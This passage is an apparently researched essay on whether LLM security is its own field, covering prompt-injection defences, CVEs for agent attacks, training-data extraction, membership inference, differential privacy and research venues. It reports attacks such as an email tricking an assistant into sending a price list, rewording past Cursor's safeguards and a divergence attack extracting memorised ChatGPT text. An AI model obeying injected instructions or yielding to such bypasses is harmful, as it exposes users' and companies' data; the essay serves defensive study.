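The cautious solution is to give the paragraph the labels of both sources, "untrusted" and "internal". Any text that draws on the paragraph then inherits both labels, along with the labels of any other sources it uses. After enough steps, everything the assistant writes has every label, and a strict policy would let it send nothing. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion and treats it as an open research problem. Among other things, it suggests removing an input and using the change in the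 agent's actions to estimate how much that input mattered. This would be an experiment on a model, with an uncertain result, and an operating system does nothing closely comparable when it tracks files.

Digital signatures would help only partly. If Bob signs his email, the company can confirm that he wrote it, but his instruction to attach the price list is still unauthorised.

#### Security decisions that need a model

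Xiang and colleagues conclude that some security decisions will still need an LLM or another learned model. For example, after the billing service moves, the system has to determine whether the new address serves the user's purpose or adds a risky source of data. A program can check whether an address is on a list, but writing rules for every such judgement would be impractical.

They know that an attacker could also mislead the judge, so they would restrict what it sees and decides. It would receive a structured description of the proposed change to the plan, without the web page that prompted it, and would decide only whether the change was acceptable. Alternatively, a model could write a small program to check the next result, for example by requiring that a revenue figure come from a particular table and contain only digits. They prefer rules like these to a judge wherever rules are enough.

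This approach conflicts with *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which accepts help from models but calls for an independent monitor to authorise every protected action. Xiang and colleagues accept that their approach rules out a complete formal guarantee, and aim to make attacks difficult and resource-intensive. Their restricted judge would probably be harder to fool than a model that reads the whole web page. But the attacker may have influenced the proposed change, including the new address, so the judge can still receive adversarial input. Testing the judge would require the adaptive attacks developed in adversarial machine learning.

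They also describe cases that even a perfect model could not settle. If Alice asks for a summary of her urgent emails, only she can say what she considers urgent. A system can ask her, but Willison warns that people who have to approve many actions start approving everything.

A company can avoid many of these problems by building an assistant that does less. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* proposes restricting agents so that they cannot carry out arbitrary tasks. An assistant that only answers questions about deliveries could have fixed permissions and a fixed policy, much like a phone app, and ordinary computer security would cover most of what it needs. Ordinary security covers less as the assistant becomes more general. The remaining questions, about how to translate intentions into rules and how to trace influence through a model, are the best candidates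 for problems that belong to LLM security itself.

### Recording a flaw and fixing it

Security teams rely on public lists to track flaws. A CVE entry, like the one for EchoLeak, describes a flaw in a particular product, while the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists general types of weakness. OWASP, a software security foundation, publishes a list of the main risks to LLM applications and ranks prompt injection first.

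CVE entries suit the software around a model well. The attack on Claude Code, recorded as CVE-2025-55284, was possible because a command that should have required approval did not. A developer can change which commands require approval and confirm that the fix works. According to Pirch and colleagues, OpenClaw accumulated more than 100 CVE entries within about six months of its release in November 2025, including 5 of critical severity and 41 of high severity.

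A CVE entry for the model's part in these attacks would be much less useful. It would have to describe a model that sometimes follows instructions in the documents it reads, which is true of LLMs in general. Administrators usually consult a CVE entry to find out which versions are affected and which one fixes the problem, and here no version would fix it. CWE and OWASP entries can describe such a weakness more easily, because they don't refer to one product or imply that a fix exists. For confused deputies, David C links to an existing entry, CWE-441.

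*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* offers an approach that removes part of this difficulty. If we assume that the model may request anything, the vulnerability is the missing check that let the outgoing email through, rather than the model's response to Bob's email, and a CVE entry can record that. This doesn't work for a jailbreak in which Alice gets the model to write a fraudulent email. The assistant makes no forbidden tool call and opens no forbidden file, so the only thing to fix is what the model will write.

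Retraining a model is a less complete repair than an ordinary software patch. A programmer who replaces a vulnerable database command with a prepared statement stops every wording of the attack. A developer who trains a model on Bob's email makes that wording, and probably similar ones, less likely to succeed. The researcher who attacked Cursor got past its built-in safeguards with simple changes of wording. After retraining, a developer can report how often particular attacks succeeded in a given number of attempts, but cannot honestly mark the flaw as fixed.

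The result can also change even if the application's code stays the same. Pirch and colleagues repeated their attacks on IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5 in place of the original model. Most still worked, some needed different wording, and with GPT-5.5 the attempt to read another user's data did not succeed within the researchers' token budget. To know which of these results applied, an administrator would need to know which model IronClaw was using as well as its version, and would have to repeat the tests whenever the provider changed the model.

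## Does privacy belong to the same field?

Alice's assistant could expose facts about people in three ways. The model might repeat text from its training data, such as a phone number on an old web page. The application might pass on data it holds in a prompt, a stored memory or a connected file. Or the model might use hints in Bob's messages to infer a fact that nobody gave it, such as which city he lives in.

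| Problem | Without an attacker | With an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage of training data | The model answers an ordinary question with a stranger's phone number | Someone sends thousands of prompts to bring out training text |
| Leakage from prompts, memory or files | The assistant reads a private detail aloud in a meeting | Bob's email gets the assistant to send him the price list |
| Inference of personal facts | A chatbot builds up a profile of its own user | A stalker gives a model someone's posts and asks where she lives |

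None of the three problems needs an attacker. In *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) note that innocent users may also see repeated training data, and that agents can leak private data with or without a malicious outsider. They attribute inference only to malicious users, but the privacy working group at the 2025 Dagstuhl seminar adds that chatbots can infer their own users' preferences, vulnerabilities and political leanings (reported by Günnemann and colleagues). LLMSEC's narrow definition of security would therefore cover only part of each problem.

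### Text that a model repeats

A model has memorised a passage if it gives that passage an unusually high probability because the passage was in its training data. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce a memorised passage by prompting it. A model can memorise a passage that no known prompt extracts.

In an early method for studying memorisation, researchers insert made-up sequences, called canaries, into the training data and later try to recover them. According to the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues used canaries in 2019 to demonstrate "unintended memorization", which does not obviously help a model handle new text. The survey also notes that learning some kinds of problem accurately may require some memorisation.

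In 2021, Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders could extract training text from a language model. They had the model generate a large amount of text, sometimes starting from snippets of web pages, and ranked the results by how likely they were to be memorised. This produced hundreds of exact training sequences, some rare and sensitive. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted gigabytes of training data from various models. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) describes how they also got round ChatGPT's safety training with a "divergence attack", which used simple, repetitive strings to make ChatGPT output memorised text.

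*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) explains the usual test for extraction. Researchers give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data, and extraction succeeds if the model continues with exactly the other 50. Success is more likely with larger models, longer prompts and text that occurs more often in the training data.

Researchers have since moved from short passages to whole books. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites work in which open-weight models had memorised certain copyrighted books so thoroughly that researchers could reconstruct them almost completely. This is weaker evidence about private individuals, because a famous book may appear in the training data many times, while Bob's phone number may appear once.

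*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) showed that a filter blocking exact matches to the training data misses memorised content that a model reproduces with small changes. For example, a phone number written with different spacing could pass the filter and still reveal private information.

#### Memorised or merely predictable?

A model may also complete a passage correctly because the ending is easy to guess. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue that many studies don't separate guessing from memorization. They re-created one published method, which searches for a short prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence. It worked on a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also on something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in the 2026 NBA Finals,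 long after the model's training had ended.

Their remedy is to compare each passage with similar passages that the model never saw. The researcher gives every passage a score for how readily the model produces it, and calculates

p = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1),

where N is the number of unseen passages. If there are 99 of them and none scores as high as the passage under test, p is 1/100. The researcher can then claim memorisation with at most a 1% chance that the method would have flagged an unseen passage. A low score proves nothing, because another prompt might have worked.

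Cooper and colleagues tested the open model OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia entries from its training data. The model correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.5% of passages. It did the same for about 1.8% of passages from entries it had not seen, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was good guessing. Counting such short matches can make a model appear to leak much more training data than it does.

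They also found that a model can memorise a passage yet be so unlikely to produce it that no one could send enough prompts to see it appear. Even a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ of producing a 50-token passage from a book could indicate that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised it, since the model gave comparable unseen text even lower probabilities. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a passage extractable only if the model has demonstrably memorised it and will almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

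#### How serious is the risk?

Mireshghallah and Li think the privacy threat from models repeating pre-training data word for word is overrated. Developers usually pre-train on enormous datasets and go through them only about once, so a model is unlikely to repeat a fact verbatim if it appears fewer than four times. They worry more about fine-tuning, where developers use smaller datasets and train on them repeatedly. They cite a study in which fine-tuning raised memorisation rates from 0–5% to 60–75%.

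The Dagstuhl privacy group agrees that fine-tuning can increase leakage, and mentions medical notes and customer chats as typical data. Alice's company would probably create a greater risk by fine-tuning a model on its customers' emails than by using one trained only on web data. But the group is more concerned about public data than Mireshghallah and Li are. People's personal details are often online without their consent, and someone who deletes a page cannot remove it from a model that has already learned from it.

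### Membership inference

A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Membership alone can reveal private information. If a hospital fine-tuned a model on its cancer patients' records, anyone who learned that Bob's record was included would learn that he had cancer.

The simplest attack measures the model's loss on the text, which is low when the model predicts the text well. But a cliché has a low loss whether or not the model was trained on it. Stronger attacks therefore compare the loss with another model's loss on the same text, or with how much an ordinary compression program shrinks the text.

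Researchers usually report an AUC, the probability that the attack scores a randomly chosen training text higher than a randomly chosen unseen text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Several studies had reported AUCs of about 0.8 for LLMs. But in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues tried five attacks on models of up to 12 billion parameters. They got less than 0.6 on almost every kind of text, with computer code the exception.

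Duan and colleagues traced the earlier success to how researchers had chosen the unseen texts. Many had used texts written after the model's training ended, so the attack could succeed by distinguishing old text from new. When Duan and colleagues drew the training texts and the unseen texts from the same collection, most of the attack's advantage disappeared. Cooper and colleagues use newer Wikipedia entries as unseen text, so differences in date could affect their comparison too. They acknowledge that researchers can only do their best to match the two groups.

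Duan and colleagues also question what membership means for text. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in an unseen Wikipedia sample also occurred in the training data. When they changed a few tokens in a training text, the attacks confidently classified the edited text as unseen, even though it could still contain the same private facts.

This left open whether LLMs resist membership inference or the attacks were just weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested LiRA, an attack that takes much more compute. The attacker trains many reference models on random halves of a dataset, so that some have seen a given text and others have not. The attacker then checks whether the target model's loss on that text is closer to the losses of the models that saw it or of those that did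 not.

Hayes and colleagues trained over 4,000 reference models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. Under normal training, LiRA's AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, depending on the size of the target. Training a small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

These results explain most of the disagreement. Badly matched texts had made the attacks look strong. In fair tests, attacks that needed little computation performed close to chance, and LiRA, which needs far more, did somewhat better. Few attackers could afford to use LiRA against a commercial model, since it requires training many similar models. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how easily they could infer a text's membership and how easily they could extract it, so a developer who tests for only one of these risks may miss the other.

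### Differential privacy

Both kinds of test can reveal a leak, but neither can rule one out. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one item in the training data can affect the result. A training procedure M has this property if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set of outcomes S,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

P is probability, which is needed because training involves random choices. D and D′ are identical except that one lacks a single privacy unit, the item the guarantee protects. S can be any set of possible trained models, for example all those that complete "Bob's phone number is" correctly. ε (epsilon) limits how much the unit can change the probability of S. With ε = 0 and δ = 0, the unit would have no effect, while with ε = 2 it could make S at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely. δ (delta) is a small extra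 allowance.

Because S can be any set, the guarantee doesn't depend on which prompts an attacker tries or what the attacker already knows.

Developers usually obtain the guarantee with a method called DP-SGD. At each training step, the program calculates how each example would change the model's weights, limits the size of that change, and adds random noise to the combined changes. The noise makes it hard to tell whether any one example was in the training data, but it also makes the model learn less well.

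#### When Bob appears more than once

Suppose the privacy unit is one sequence of tokens, with ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and a model trained without any text about Bob would have a one in a million chance of giving his phone number correctly. If his number appears in one training sequence, the differential privacy guarantee limits this chance to about 7.4 in a million.

If it appears in k sequences, removing Bob means removing all of them. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit!*, give a simple rule for this case: ε becomes kε, and δ becomes δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). Applied to Bob, the rule gives these limits:

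| Sequences with Bob's number | ε for all of them together | Highest chance the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 in a million |
| 2 | 4 | 55 in a million |
| 3 | 6 | 403 in a million |
| 5 | 10 | 2.2% |
| 6 | 12 | 16% |
| 7 | 14 | No limit |

At seven sequences the formula's upper limit is above 100%, so it no longer restricts anything. The real chance could be far lower than these limits, and Chua and colleagues note that researchers have proved tighter ones for DP-SGD. But Bob's protection still weakens each time his number appears in another sequence.

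If the privacy unit is a person, D and D′ differ by everything that person contributed. With the same ε and δ, the limit for Bob stays at 7.4 in a million whether he contributed one sequence or seven. *Differentially Private Language Models Benefit from Public Pre-training* (2020) already treated all of one individual's sentences as a single group.

Chua and colleagues studied fine-tuning on emails from the energy company Enron. The median sender had written two of the training records, but one had written 5,049, so a privacy guarantee for each record would protect people very unequally. To protect all of a sender's records together, the researchers either averaged each person's effect on the weights before limiting it and adding noise, or limited how many records each person contributed and used the rule that extends a guarantee for one record to a group of records.

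Both methods reduced the quality of the model. With the group method and up to ten records per sender, perplexity rose from 19.5 without privacy to 28.5 with ε = 8 and 35.2 with ε = 1.

Even this doesn't fully solve Bob's problem, because the unit in the Enron experiment is the sender. If five of Alice's colleagues quote Bob's phone number in their emails, it belongs to five units. The Dagstuhl privacy group recognises this difficulty and says that auditors have to decide from the context whether to protect documents, all of a user's data or particular secrets that several users share.

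#### VaultGemma

Google used differential privacy throughout the pre-training of VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model released in September 2025. *VaultGemma* (2025), the technical report, gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for sequences of 1,024 tokens, the same values as in Bob's example.

A sequence does not correspond to a person, or even to a document. The developers split long documents across several sequences and combined short ones. They also included some documents as many as seven times, and each copy counts as a separate unit. If Bob's number were in one of those documents, the guarantee would, by the simple rule, put no limit on his one in a million chance.

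Sinha and McKenna (2025), in *VaultGemma*, a post on Google's research blog, explain that in practice the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally provide a fact that occurs in many. They say protecting whole users would be better where the data clearly belong to particular users. That is rarely the case with text from the web.

Google tested VaultGemma on about a million training samples with the usual 50-token test and found no memorisation, even allowing for small differences. But few of those samples are likely to occur many times in the training data. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B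 and 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B.

This doesn't break the guarantee, which was never meant to protect repeated text. Diwan and colleagues also had no access to Google's training data and didn't compare the results with passages the model hadn't seen, so some of the 7.6% may be text the model could predict without having memorized it. In one of their examples, though, VaultGemma was given the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a string of characters that looks random, and produced the second half, which it would have had almost no chance of guessing.

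The privacy guarantee also made VaultGemma less capable. It scored 11.2% on the general knowledge test TriviaQA, while Gemma 3 1B, which has no such guarantee, scored 39.8%. But Gemma 3 had a newer design, so privacy may not account for the whole gap. Google compares VaultGemma's usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

### Data that the application holds

Differential privacy in training does not protect a document that the software puts in Alice's prompt. Adding noise to the delivery date in that document would not work either, because the assistant needs the exact date to answer Bob.

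Some leaks of this kind do not involve the model. Mireshghallah and Li describe a DeepSeek database that researchers found open to the public in January 2025, with chat histories among more than a million lines of logs. This was an ordinary failure of access control. Users of xAI's chatbot Grok made over 370,000 conversations searchable by pressing a share button whose effect they misunderstood.

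In other cases the model contributes to the privacy problem. An assistant with a long memory may bring up a user's illness when she only wanted help with a letter, or read it aloud in public. An attacker can also steal such data by prompt injection, as EchoLeak showed. The Dagstuhl group considers it particularly hard to keep private data in a prompt from leaking in later interactions.

Deletion also becomes harder. If Bob asks the company to erase his data, it can delete his emails and any memory the assistant saved about him. But if it has also fine-tuned a model on those emails, deleting them won't remove what the model learned from them. The Dagstuhl group warns that the boundaries between stored data, the model's memory and temporary inferences are blurring, which complicates risk assessments under the GDPR, Europe's data protection law.

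#### Contextual integrity

Access control determines who may read a file, but people also care about what happens to the information afterwards. Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy means that information flows in ways that fit its context. Whether a flow fits depends on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared.

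Suppose Alice sends her employer a doctor's note to explain an absence, on the understanding that the company will use it only for sick leave. Attaching the note to a request for leave is an appropriate flow of information. But it would be wrong for her assistant to tell Bob that his order is late because Alice has been having chemotherapy, even though the assistant had permission to read the note and to write to Bob.

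Researchers have turned this idea into tests for models. In ConfAIde, a 2023 benchmark that Mireshghallah also worked on, GPT-4 revealed private information inappropriately 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57%. Those models are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones. A newer benchmark, CIMemories, applies contextual integrity to persistent memory, and *FORGETMENOT* (2026) cites it in an audit of commercial agents.

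Researchers disagree about how well models can apply the theory. Mireshghallah and Li find it valuable but hard to put into practice, and think it is too early to give agents full access to people's social lives while models handle context unreliably. The Dagstuhl group is more hopeful. It suggests that LLMs may protect privacy better than older tools because they can interpret language and context. For example, an LLM could remove secrets that a simple search for names would miss. However, the group says researchers still have to define privacy in this setting and make sure attackers can't bypass the safeguards.

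A benchmark needs a correct answer for each case, but laws, customs and personal preferences sometimes conflict. Some people would want Bob to know only that Alice was ill, and others would want him to know nothing. This is the same problem as the unwritten policy, except that the company can't settle it alone, because the information belongs to Alice.

### Facts the model was never given

People can reveal personal details without stating them. If Bob writes that he'll collect his order after the tram strike and mentions a local holiday, a reader who knows the region might guess his city. In 2023, Staab and colleagues showed that LLMs could make such guesses from ordinary text. Mireshghallah and Li, who summarise the work, say a model can infer details such as location, occupation and ethnicity.

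Earlier research on inferring personal attributes mostly concerned the numerical representations inside machine learning systems. An attacker needed access to those representations and some expertise. With an LLM, anyone can paste in someone's posts and ask it to infer such attributes.

Later work has extended the finding more than replicated it. Mendes and colleagues (2024) studied how models work out where a photograph was taken. In April 2025, users found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini could often do this from pictures of dim bars and street corners. These reports came from a social media trend rather than a controlled experiment, and people are more likely to post impressive guesses than failures.

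Agents that search the web can also gather scattered facts. Mireshghallah and Li show an example in which ChatGPT, while preparing a research report, found the name of a person's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. Websites sometimes ask for a pet's name to reset a password, so the name could help a thief take over an account. The cat's name was already published, whereas the model in Staab's case inferred an unpublished fact.

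The methods for protecting training data offer little help against either. A model can guess Bob's city because thousands of documents connect that holiday with that region, and differential privacy is designed to let models learn what many documents have in common. A model trained on no text about Bob could make the same guess. Access control can't prevent the guess if Bob posted the messages publicly.

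### Where research effort goes

Mireshghallah and Li think researchers are concentrating on the wrong problems. They took 1,322 papers on AI privacy, published between 2016 and 2025 at eight leading conferences in machine learning, language processing and security, and assigned each to one of five kinds of incident.

| Kind of incident | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| The model repeats training data | 48.4% |
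| Chats leak through the provider or its policies | 43.6% |
| The model infers personal attributes | 5.8% |
| Data leak through prompts, retrieval or agents | 2.0% |
| The model gathers scattered public facts | 0.2% |

The categories are broader than their names suggest. The first includes model theft, and the second includes most research on encryption and on training without collecting everyone's data in one place. The count also covers AI in general and begins years before anyone used LLM agents, which partly explains why so few of the papers are about agents.

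GPT-4.1 classified the papers and agreed with a human on 96% of a sample of 50. If 4% of the labels in the whole set were wrong, about 53 papers would be mislabeled, more than the roughly 29 in the two smallest categories combined. Errors of that size would have little effect on the two largest shares, but the smallest shares are too uncertain to rank.

The figures therefore support the claim that researchers have neglected inference and agents, though the gap may be smaller for recent work on LLMs alone. Whether this neglect is a mistake depends on how much harm each kind of incident causes. Mireshghallah and Li give many examples of harm but no measurements for comparing the kinds of incident.

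The three smallest categories together made up 4.4% of the papers at machine learning conferences, 13.4% at security conferences and 20% at language processing conferences. Privacy research is thus spread across all three kinds of conference, and the problem a researcher chooses seems to depend partly on where she publishes.

### What privacy shares with security

The Dagstuhl privacy group says that researchers already understood attacks and defences for older machine learning well, but that those results do not always apply directly to LLMs. LLMs are general-purpose, which gives attackers more opportunities and makes it harder to decide what the privacy unit should be. Giovanni Cherubin, a member of the group, warned in a talk at the seminar that applying the older knowledge to LLMs can lead to mistakes. Membership inference supports his warning, because although the attack still has a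 clear definition, researchers had to rethink what counted as a fair test and even what it meant for a text to be in the training data.

The case for including privacy in LLM security is strongest for leakage from prompts, memory and files. This leakage occurs in the same application that LLM security studies, it is a loss of confidentiality, and its remedies include access control and tracking where data go. If the assistant gives Bob another customer's delivery date, a security engineer and a privacy engineer would look for the same missing check.

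Research on training data leakage shares much of its method with security research. Researchers specify an attacker, try to extract data and test whether a defence holds. Some researchers, including Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, have studied extraction, prompt injection and jailbreaks. But research on leakage also continues older work on privacy in machine learning, which supplied both membership inference and differential privacy. LLMs add the problem of determining which pieces of text belong to whom.

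Some privacy complaints involve no security failure. In 2025, Anthropic began using consumers' conversations for training unless they opted out, and began keeping that data for five years instead of 30 days. A user may object to this even if nobody breaks in and the company follows its own policy. Law and research on how people understand consent are more useful for assessing that objection than a test of the model would be.

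Inference is the hardest privacy problem to fit into LLM security. If a stalker asks a model where a woman lives and it works out the answer from her public posts, he hasn't broken into anything, and the model has done what its user asked. The case resembles using a model to attack someone else, and the victim may never have used an LLM. A developer could train the model to refuse such requests, and the stalker would then need a jailbreak, which security researchers know how to study. But the developer would first have to decide when working out where someone lives is wrong, since a relative looking for a missing person might ask the same question.

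## Does it have the institutions and methods of a research field?

Mireshghallah and Li found that papers on AI privacy are spread across conferences in machine learning, natural language processing and computer security. Research on attacks against LLMs is similarly scattered, but since 2023 some researchers working on these attacks have been creating their own venues.

### A special interest group and its workshop

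The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a society for researchers who study how computers process language, has a special interest group on security called SIGSEC. Its founders proposed it on 21 July 2023, according to ACL's *The First Workshop on LLM Security* (2025), the proceedings of the group's first workshop. Leon Derczynski, one of garak's developers, became president.

In its founding announcement, ACL SIGSEC offered free membership, regular talks and an annual workshop. It wanted to connect computational linguists with information security researchers, who were already trying to connect with them. The first talks it advertised covered recovering a text from the list of numbers that represents its meaning, negotiation between LLM agents, and privacy leaks in machine learning systems.

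Activity then seems to have slowed. As of March 2026, ACL SIGSEC's public mailing list contained 13 conversations, ten of them about talks. Nobody started a conversation between the end of January 2024 and 24 March 2025, when the group circulated the call for papers for its first workshop, LLMSEC. The group had opened a Slack chat in December 2023, so some discussion may have moved there.

LLMSEC took place on 1 August 2025. The organisers received 34 submissions and accepted 16, six as talks and ten as posters. About a third of the 87 people on the programme committee worked for companies or for themselves. Job titles also show some hiring in the subject. The call for papers lists Derczynski as "Principal Scientist in LLM Security" at Nvidia.

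LLMSEC's organisers describe natural language processing, machine learning security and traditional cybersecurity as merging, and write that no one group has all the answers. They say companies see advanced attacks and deflect them quickly without publishing the details, while academics find new types of attack and analyse them in depth. To get some of the companies' knowledge published, the organisers invited "war stories", papers of up to four pages that did not need new measurements.

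It is unclear whether LLMSEC met again in 2026. In March 2026, the ACL's online archive listed only the 2025 workshop under *Special Interest Group for Security*, but the ACL did not hold its 2026 conference until July. Two related workshops planned to meet at that conference, *PrivateNLP 2026* on 3 July and the sixth workshop on trustworthy language processing on 4 July.

### A week at Dagstuhl

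The Dagstuhl seminar on the security and privacy of LLMs ran from 9 to 14 November 2025. Günnemann and colleagues list 40 participants from universities, research institutes and companies including Microsoft, IBM, Apple and Cisco. The participants heard ten talks, split into six working groups and spent the last day on future research. The organisers wanted to bring together people from AI, security, privacy and natural language processing, and encouraged different perspectives because much of the research is still exploratory.

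None of the seminar's 40 participants is listed as an organiser, reviewer, speaker or author in LLMSEC's proceedings, although the two events were about three months apart and covered much the same subject. Both events are small, and a seminar in Germany will draw many participants from nearby, so this is weak evidence about the whole community. But the two groups hardly look like one specialty under the definition that Milojević and Leydesdorff adopt, in which members have much stronger ties to each other than to outsiders.

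The groups around LLMSEC, Dagstuhl and SIGSEC have some indirect ties. Heather Lent, who reviewed for LLMSEC, and Lea Schönherr, who went to Dagstuhl, gave talks at *Foundations of Language Model Security*, a workshop at the European machine learning conference EurIPS. Sahar Abdelnabi, who gave one of SIGSEC's first talks, had already written *Not what you've signed up for*, a paper on indirect prompt injection, with Mario Fritz, who also went to Dagstuhl. These links resemble the network stage in Mullins's model of how specialties form, when small groups communicate but do not yet form a single cluster.

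### The older homes

Most of this research still appears in venues that predate LLM security. *Not what you've signed up for* appeared in 2023 at AISec, a workshop on AI and security attached to CCS, one of the four leading security conferences. Carlini and Wagner had presented their attacks on ten detectors of adversarial images at AISec's tenth meeting, in 2017. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* appeared at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. AgentDojo, the standard set of tests for prompt injection, appeared at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

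The best count of LLM papers at the main security conferences is in *Chasing Shadows* by Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025). They searched the 2023 and 2024 programmes of IEEE S&P, NDSS, CCS, USENIX Security and four software engineering conferences. They included papers that dealt with security and could not have made their contribution without an LLM. They checked more than 1,000 candidates by hand and kept 72.

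Only 38 of those papers studied the security or safety of LLMs themselves. The other 34 used LLMs for security tasks, such as finding or repairing flaws in ordinary programs. Evertz and colleagues call all of this "LLM security research", but a researcher who uses an LLM to find a bug in a web server is not studying how LLMs fail. The 38 papers came from eight conferences over two years, and the count isn't broken down by conference. It leaves out AISec, SaTML and every conference on machine learning or language processing, so it is only a minimum for the amount of work on LLM security.

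Workshops divide in the same way. The organisers of the NDSS Symposium's *Workshop on LLM Assisted Security and Trust Exploration (LAST-X) 2026* were interested in using LLMs to test hardware and software, so it belongs with the 34 papers. SeT-LLM, at the data-mining conference KDD in August 2026, and *Foundations of Language Model Security*, planned for NeurIPS 2026, deal with the security of the models and the applications around them.

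The new workshops therefore depend on hosts from several older fields. ACL is a society for language processing, KDD a data-mining conference and NeurIPS a machine learning conference. A researcher can attend a meeting on LLM security without leaving her own field, which helps the subject spread but gives her little reason to join a separate community.

### Nine pitfalls in 72 papers

In a field with settled methods, reviewers should catch the common mistakes before a paper appears. Evertz and colleagues looked for nine such mistakes, which they call pitfalls, in the 72 papers. Two members of a team of fifteen read each paper independently and then discussed their differences. They referred 25 of the 648 decisions to a larger group.

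They marked a pitfall as present, partly present or likely present. "Likely present" means that the circumstances suggested the pitfall but did not prove it, for example when a test set had been online before the model's training data cutoff.

| Pitfall | Papers where fully present | Papers where fully, partly or likely present | Papers that discussed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper does not identify the exact model | 53 | 62 | 0 |
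| Test data may have been in the training data | 15 | 47 | 10 |
| The paper generalises from the models tested to others | 14 | 34 | 5 |
| The input is too long for the model, which sees only part of it | 14 | 24 | 10 |
| One fixed or vague prompt serves for every model | 13 | 23 | 5 |
| The model may rely on irrelevant features of the data | 4 | 22 | 2 |
| Training data from the internet may contain poisoned text | 3 | 20 | 0 |
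| An LLM labels the data and nobody checks the labels | 8 | 15 | 9 |
| A model learns from text that other models wrote | 10 | At least 10 | 0 |

All 72 papers had at least one pitfall, fully or partly present, but 62 of them had the one in the first row, which is easy to correct. A researcher who writes only "GPT-4", for example, needs just one more line to say which version she used. Some of the other pitfalls are risks rather than errors. A paper can use a model trained on web text without any sign that poisoned pages affected its result.

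The judgements also involved some discretion. The reviewers' average agreement was 0.55, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The exact counts are less telling than how rarely the papers discussed their pitfalls. The papers mentioned fewer than one in six of the pitfalls that the reviewers found, and none mentioned the uncertainty about which model had been used.

Papers on the security or safety of LLMs did about as well as the rest. On average, 20% of the nine pitfalls were fully present in them, compared with 28% in papers on repairing software flaws and 15% in papers on fuzzing, which tests programs with unusual inputs. The pitfalls therefore seem to come with using LLMs in experiments generally, not just in research on attacks against them.

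#### How much the model version matters

Evertz and colleagues ran experiments to test whether these pitfalls change results. In one, they repeated an earlier study that had used "GPT-4" to detect hateful posts on X. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 found 82% of the hateful posts, the January 2024 version found 41%, and the later GPT-4.1 found 62%. The newer models applied a stricter definition of hate speech and classed some insults as merely toxic. A reader who tried to reproduce the study with the wrong version could conclude that the method had failed.

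In another experiment, which bears directly on LLM security, researchers gave each model a secret key, told it not to reveal the key, and then tried 1,000 times to get it, using 16 kinds of attack. The attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time against one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% against the next. For GPT-4o, the rates ranged from 0.1% to 1.0%, a difference of only about nine successes in 1,000 attempts.

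They also tested quantised models, in which the weights take up less memory because each one is stored with fewer bits. People often use these to run a model on their own computer. Here are the results for two models with 7 billion parameters, each from two distributors:

| Model and distributor | 2-bit | 4-bit | 8-bit | Not quantised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, Ollama | 69.5% | 15.5% | 14.3% | 18.2% |
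| CodeLlama, TheBloke | 67.4% | 58.2% | 63.3% | 19.4% |
| Llama 2, Ollama | 1.6% | 4.0% | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| Llama 2, TheBloke | 13.9% | 29.6% | 6.6% | 11.2% |

Evertz and colleagues suggest that heavily quantised models are more vulnerable. That holds for CodeLlama, but Ollama's version of Llama 2 resisted the attacks best at 2 bits. The results support the narrower conclusion that two researchers could both report attacking "CodeLlama 7B, 8-bit" while one found a success rate more than four times as high as the other's.

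#### Leaked, shortened and artificial data

The remaining experiments concern code, so they are less direct evidence about research on attacks. In one, Evertz and colleagues trained a model to recognise vulnerable functions and deliberately included part of the test set in its training data. Leaking a fifth of the test set raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, by 0.08 to 0.11. The score rose almost in proportion to the amount leaked.

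They then checked whether such a leak had happened by giving seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, the first halves of 100 descriptions of code changes and 100 functions from a public test set called PrimeVul. No model completed any of them correctly, which they regard as strong evidence that these models had not been trained on the data.

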